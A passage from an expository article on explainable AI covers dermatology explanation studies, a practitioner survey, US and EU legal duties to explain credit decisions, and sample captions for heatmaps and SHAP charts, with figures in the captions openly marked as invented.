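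These explanations contained more than attribution scores. An earlier study by the same group, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), describes how such a system works. Fourteen dermatologists annotated 3,611 images with the visual signs of melanoma, and the researchers trained a model to recognise those signs. The model diagnoses a melanoma if it finds at least two signs, then names them and outlines where it found them.

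The earlier study tested the system on 116 clinicians in three phases: without help, with predictions, and with predictions and explanations. The clinicians trusted the system more and were more confident in their diagnoses with explanations than with predictions alone. Because the explanations always came last, practice may account for some of the increase. Greater confidence is also a weak measure of success, since Kaur's participants were confident too.

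People could quickly check both the explanations that helped dermatologists and the highlighted words that helped Ziegler's participants fool a text classifier. A dermatologist can look at the outlined spot and see whether the sign is there, and someone altering a text can run the classifier again. A heatmap over a mole doesn't name a sign, so a lay person doesn't know what to look for. But the chance to check wasn't enough by itself for Kaur's 11 participants, who had the data open in front of them. The dermatologists also knew what each sign should look like.

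Readers without such knowledge can be shown similar cases instead. According to Adebayo and colleagues, a large study by Nguyen and colleagues (2021) found that attribution maps helped people with image tasks no more than similar training images did. In the skin experiment, similar images increased lay people's accuracy slightly more than heatmaps did, but did more harm when the model was wrong.

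### What practitioners say

People who use these methods are often satisfied with them. For *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project. Feature attribution had been used by 70.6 per cent, with 16 different techniques between them. Explanations had helped significantly, according to 44.1 per cent, and moderately, according to another 32.4 per cent. But 44.1 per cent said they didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation, and the same share had found it difficult to explain the results to end users.

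Only 34 people answered, so 44.1 per cent is 15 people. Even if the 34 had been a random sample of all practitioners, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 29 to 61 per cent. The sample wasn't random, and Moshkovitz and colleagues note that people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer. The 15 who couldn't check quality may also be different people from the 15 who found explanations very helpful.

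Other answers make the satisfaction less reassuring. More than half chose a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, and 29.4 per cent because rigorous research supported it. Nearly a quarter had either not evaluated faithfulness or assumed it. Only four of the 34 had tested their explanations on users. Such tests are also rare in research. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024, and found user studies in 11 per cent of them. They checked 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 88 per cent.

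### Reasons the law requires

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles an applicant who is refused credit to the specific principal reasons for the refusal. Telling her that she didn't reach the required score is not enough. According to the official commentary, the reasons must describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored. Interventional SHAP suits this purpose better than conditional SHAP, which can assign an importance score to a column the model never uses.

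The commentary accepts two ways of choosing the reasons in a credit-scoring system: comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for applicants who only just passed. In attribution terms, these are two baselines, and they can lead to different reasons. The applicant in the earlier chart scored +1.2 for credit use and +0.9 for late payments against the average applicant. If the model is additive, and applicants who only just passed use their credit nearly as heavily as she does but pay late no more often than average, she might score +0.3 for credit use and still +0.9 for late payments against them. Late payments would then be the main reason. The commentary allows either result and doesn't require the lender to say how a factor counted against her.

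The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the main federal regulator for this duty, said in a 2022 circular that using a complex algorithm doesn't excuse a lender from giving accurate reasons, and that lenders who rely on after-the-fact explanation methods must be able to validate them. The Bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025, so lenders should check a circular's status before relying on it, though the duty itself comes from the Act and the regulation.

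In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), a customer had been refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The EU Court of Justice ruled that the General Data Protection Regulation entitles such a person to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result from their personal data. A complex formula doesn't satisfy this right. The Court suggested that it might be enough to say how far different data would have led to a different result. A SHAP chart doesn't contain this information, so a lender has to obtain it by changing the data and running the model again.

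Even then, the applicant needs to know when the answer stops applying. Günther and colleagues imagine a bank that tells a 32-year-old applicant to raise her account balance from $4,000 to $14,000. If she saves $5,000 a year, she will be 34 when she applies again, and the advice may no longer hold. Their explanation card for a similar case, which uses old data, says that saving 100 Deutschmarks will bring approval as long as the applicant doesn't open a checking account. It also warns that a change of job could alter the decision.

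The EU AI Act adds two provisions for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that assess individuals' creditworthiness. Article 13 requires providers to make these systems transparent enough that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions the right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Günther and colleagues argue that explanation cards could help meet some of the Act's requirements. If a loan officer makes the final decision, a chart of the model's scores covers only part of what Article 86 requires, because the officer may have weighed other things.

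An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The earlier date applies to uses such as credit scoring, and the later one to AI built into regulated products. Article 13 is one of the postponed duties, but Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act, so lawyers should check its starting date separately.

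### Captions for the three displays

An applicant or doctor who receives a chart without a caption has to guess what it compares. Sarpong and Commey base their ten-item reporting checklist on the principle that a heatmap or ranking should always come with the assumptions behind it. An auditor needs that full record, but a caption has room only for the assumptions that could change a reader's decision and for warnings against the mistaken conclusions the reader is most likely to draw. The numbers in the following captions are invented.

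For a chest X-ray with an occlusion heatmap:

> The model estimates a 70 per cent probability of a collapsed lung. The software covered each of 256 patches with a blurred copy, one at a time, and recorded the change in the model's log-odds. Orange patches raised the estimate and blue patches lowered it. White patches made no difference by themselves but may matter together. The colour scale is the same for every patient. Eight of the ten strongest patches were the same when the software used grey covers instead of blurred ones. This map doesn't show where the disease is, and it can't confirm the diagnosis.

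A Grad-CAM map needs a different caption, one saying that the map has only 49 cells, leaves out evidence against the diagnosis, and was made without covering any part of the image. If the colours are rescaled for each patient, the caption should also warn against comparing them between patients.

For the applicant's bar chart:

> The model estimates this applicant's probability of default at 62 per cent. The chart compares her with 10,000 earlier applicants, starting at their average log-odds of −1.0 and ending at hers, 0.5. The lender calculated the bars with interventional SHAP. Bars to the right mark features that raised her estimated risk, and bars to the left mark features that lowered it. Repeating the calculation changed no bar by more than 0.05. In 8 of 25 retrained models, late payments had a longer bar than credit use, so the order of these two reasons depends partly on chance.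 The bars don't show how the decision would change if she earned more or used less credit, or what causes people to default.

For a text display of the words "not good":

> The model's score for "favourable" is −0.8 for this text and 0 for an empty one. The colours show how Shapley values, calculated by deleting whole words, split that difference among the words. Averaged over both orders of adding the words, "not" lowered the score by 0.95, so it is blue, and "good" raised it by 0.15, so it is red. These values are exact, but deleting "good" from the full text raises the score by 0.6. The red colour therefore doesn't mean that "good" counts in the film's favour here, or that the score would fall without it.

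A caption this long may be too much for a review with 200 words, and people may not read it. Even after a tutorial on the charts, few of Kaur's participants could accurately describe what they showed, so captions need testing on the people who will use them. A lender could show some loan officers a chart with its caption and ask which of several conclusions follow from it, then show other officers the same chart with the column names scrambled, as Kaur and colleagues did. If the second group is just as confident in the chart, the caption has to change, or the officers need a simpler model.
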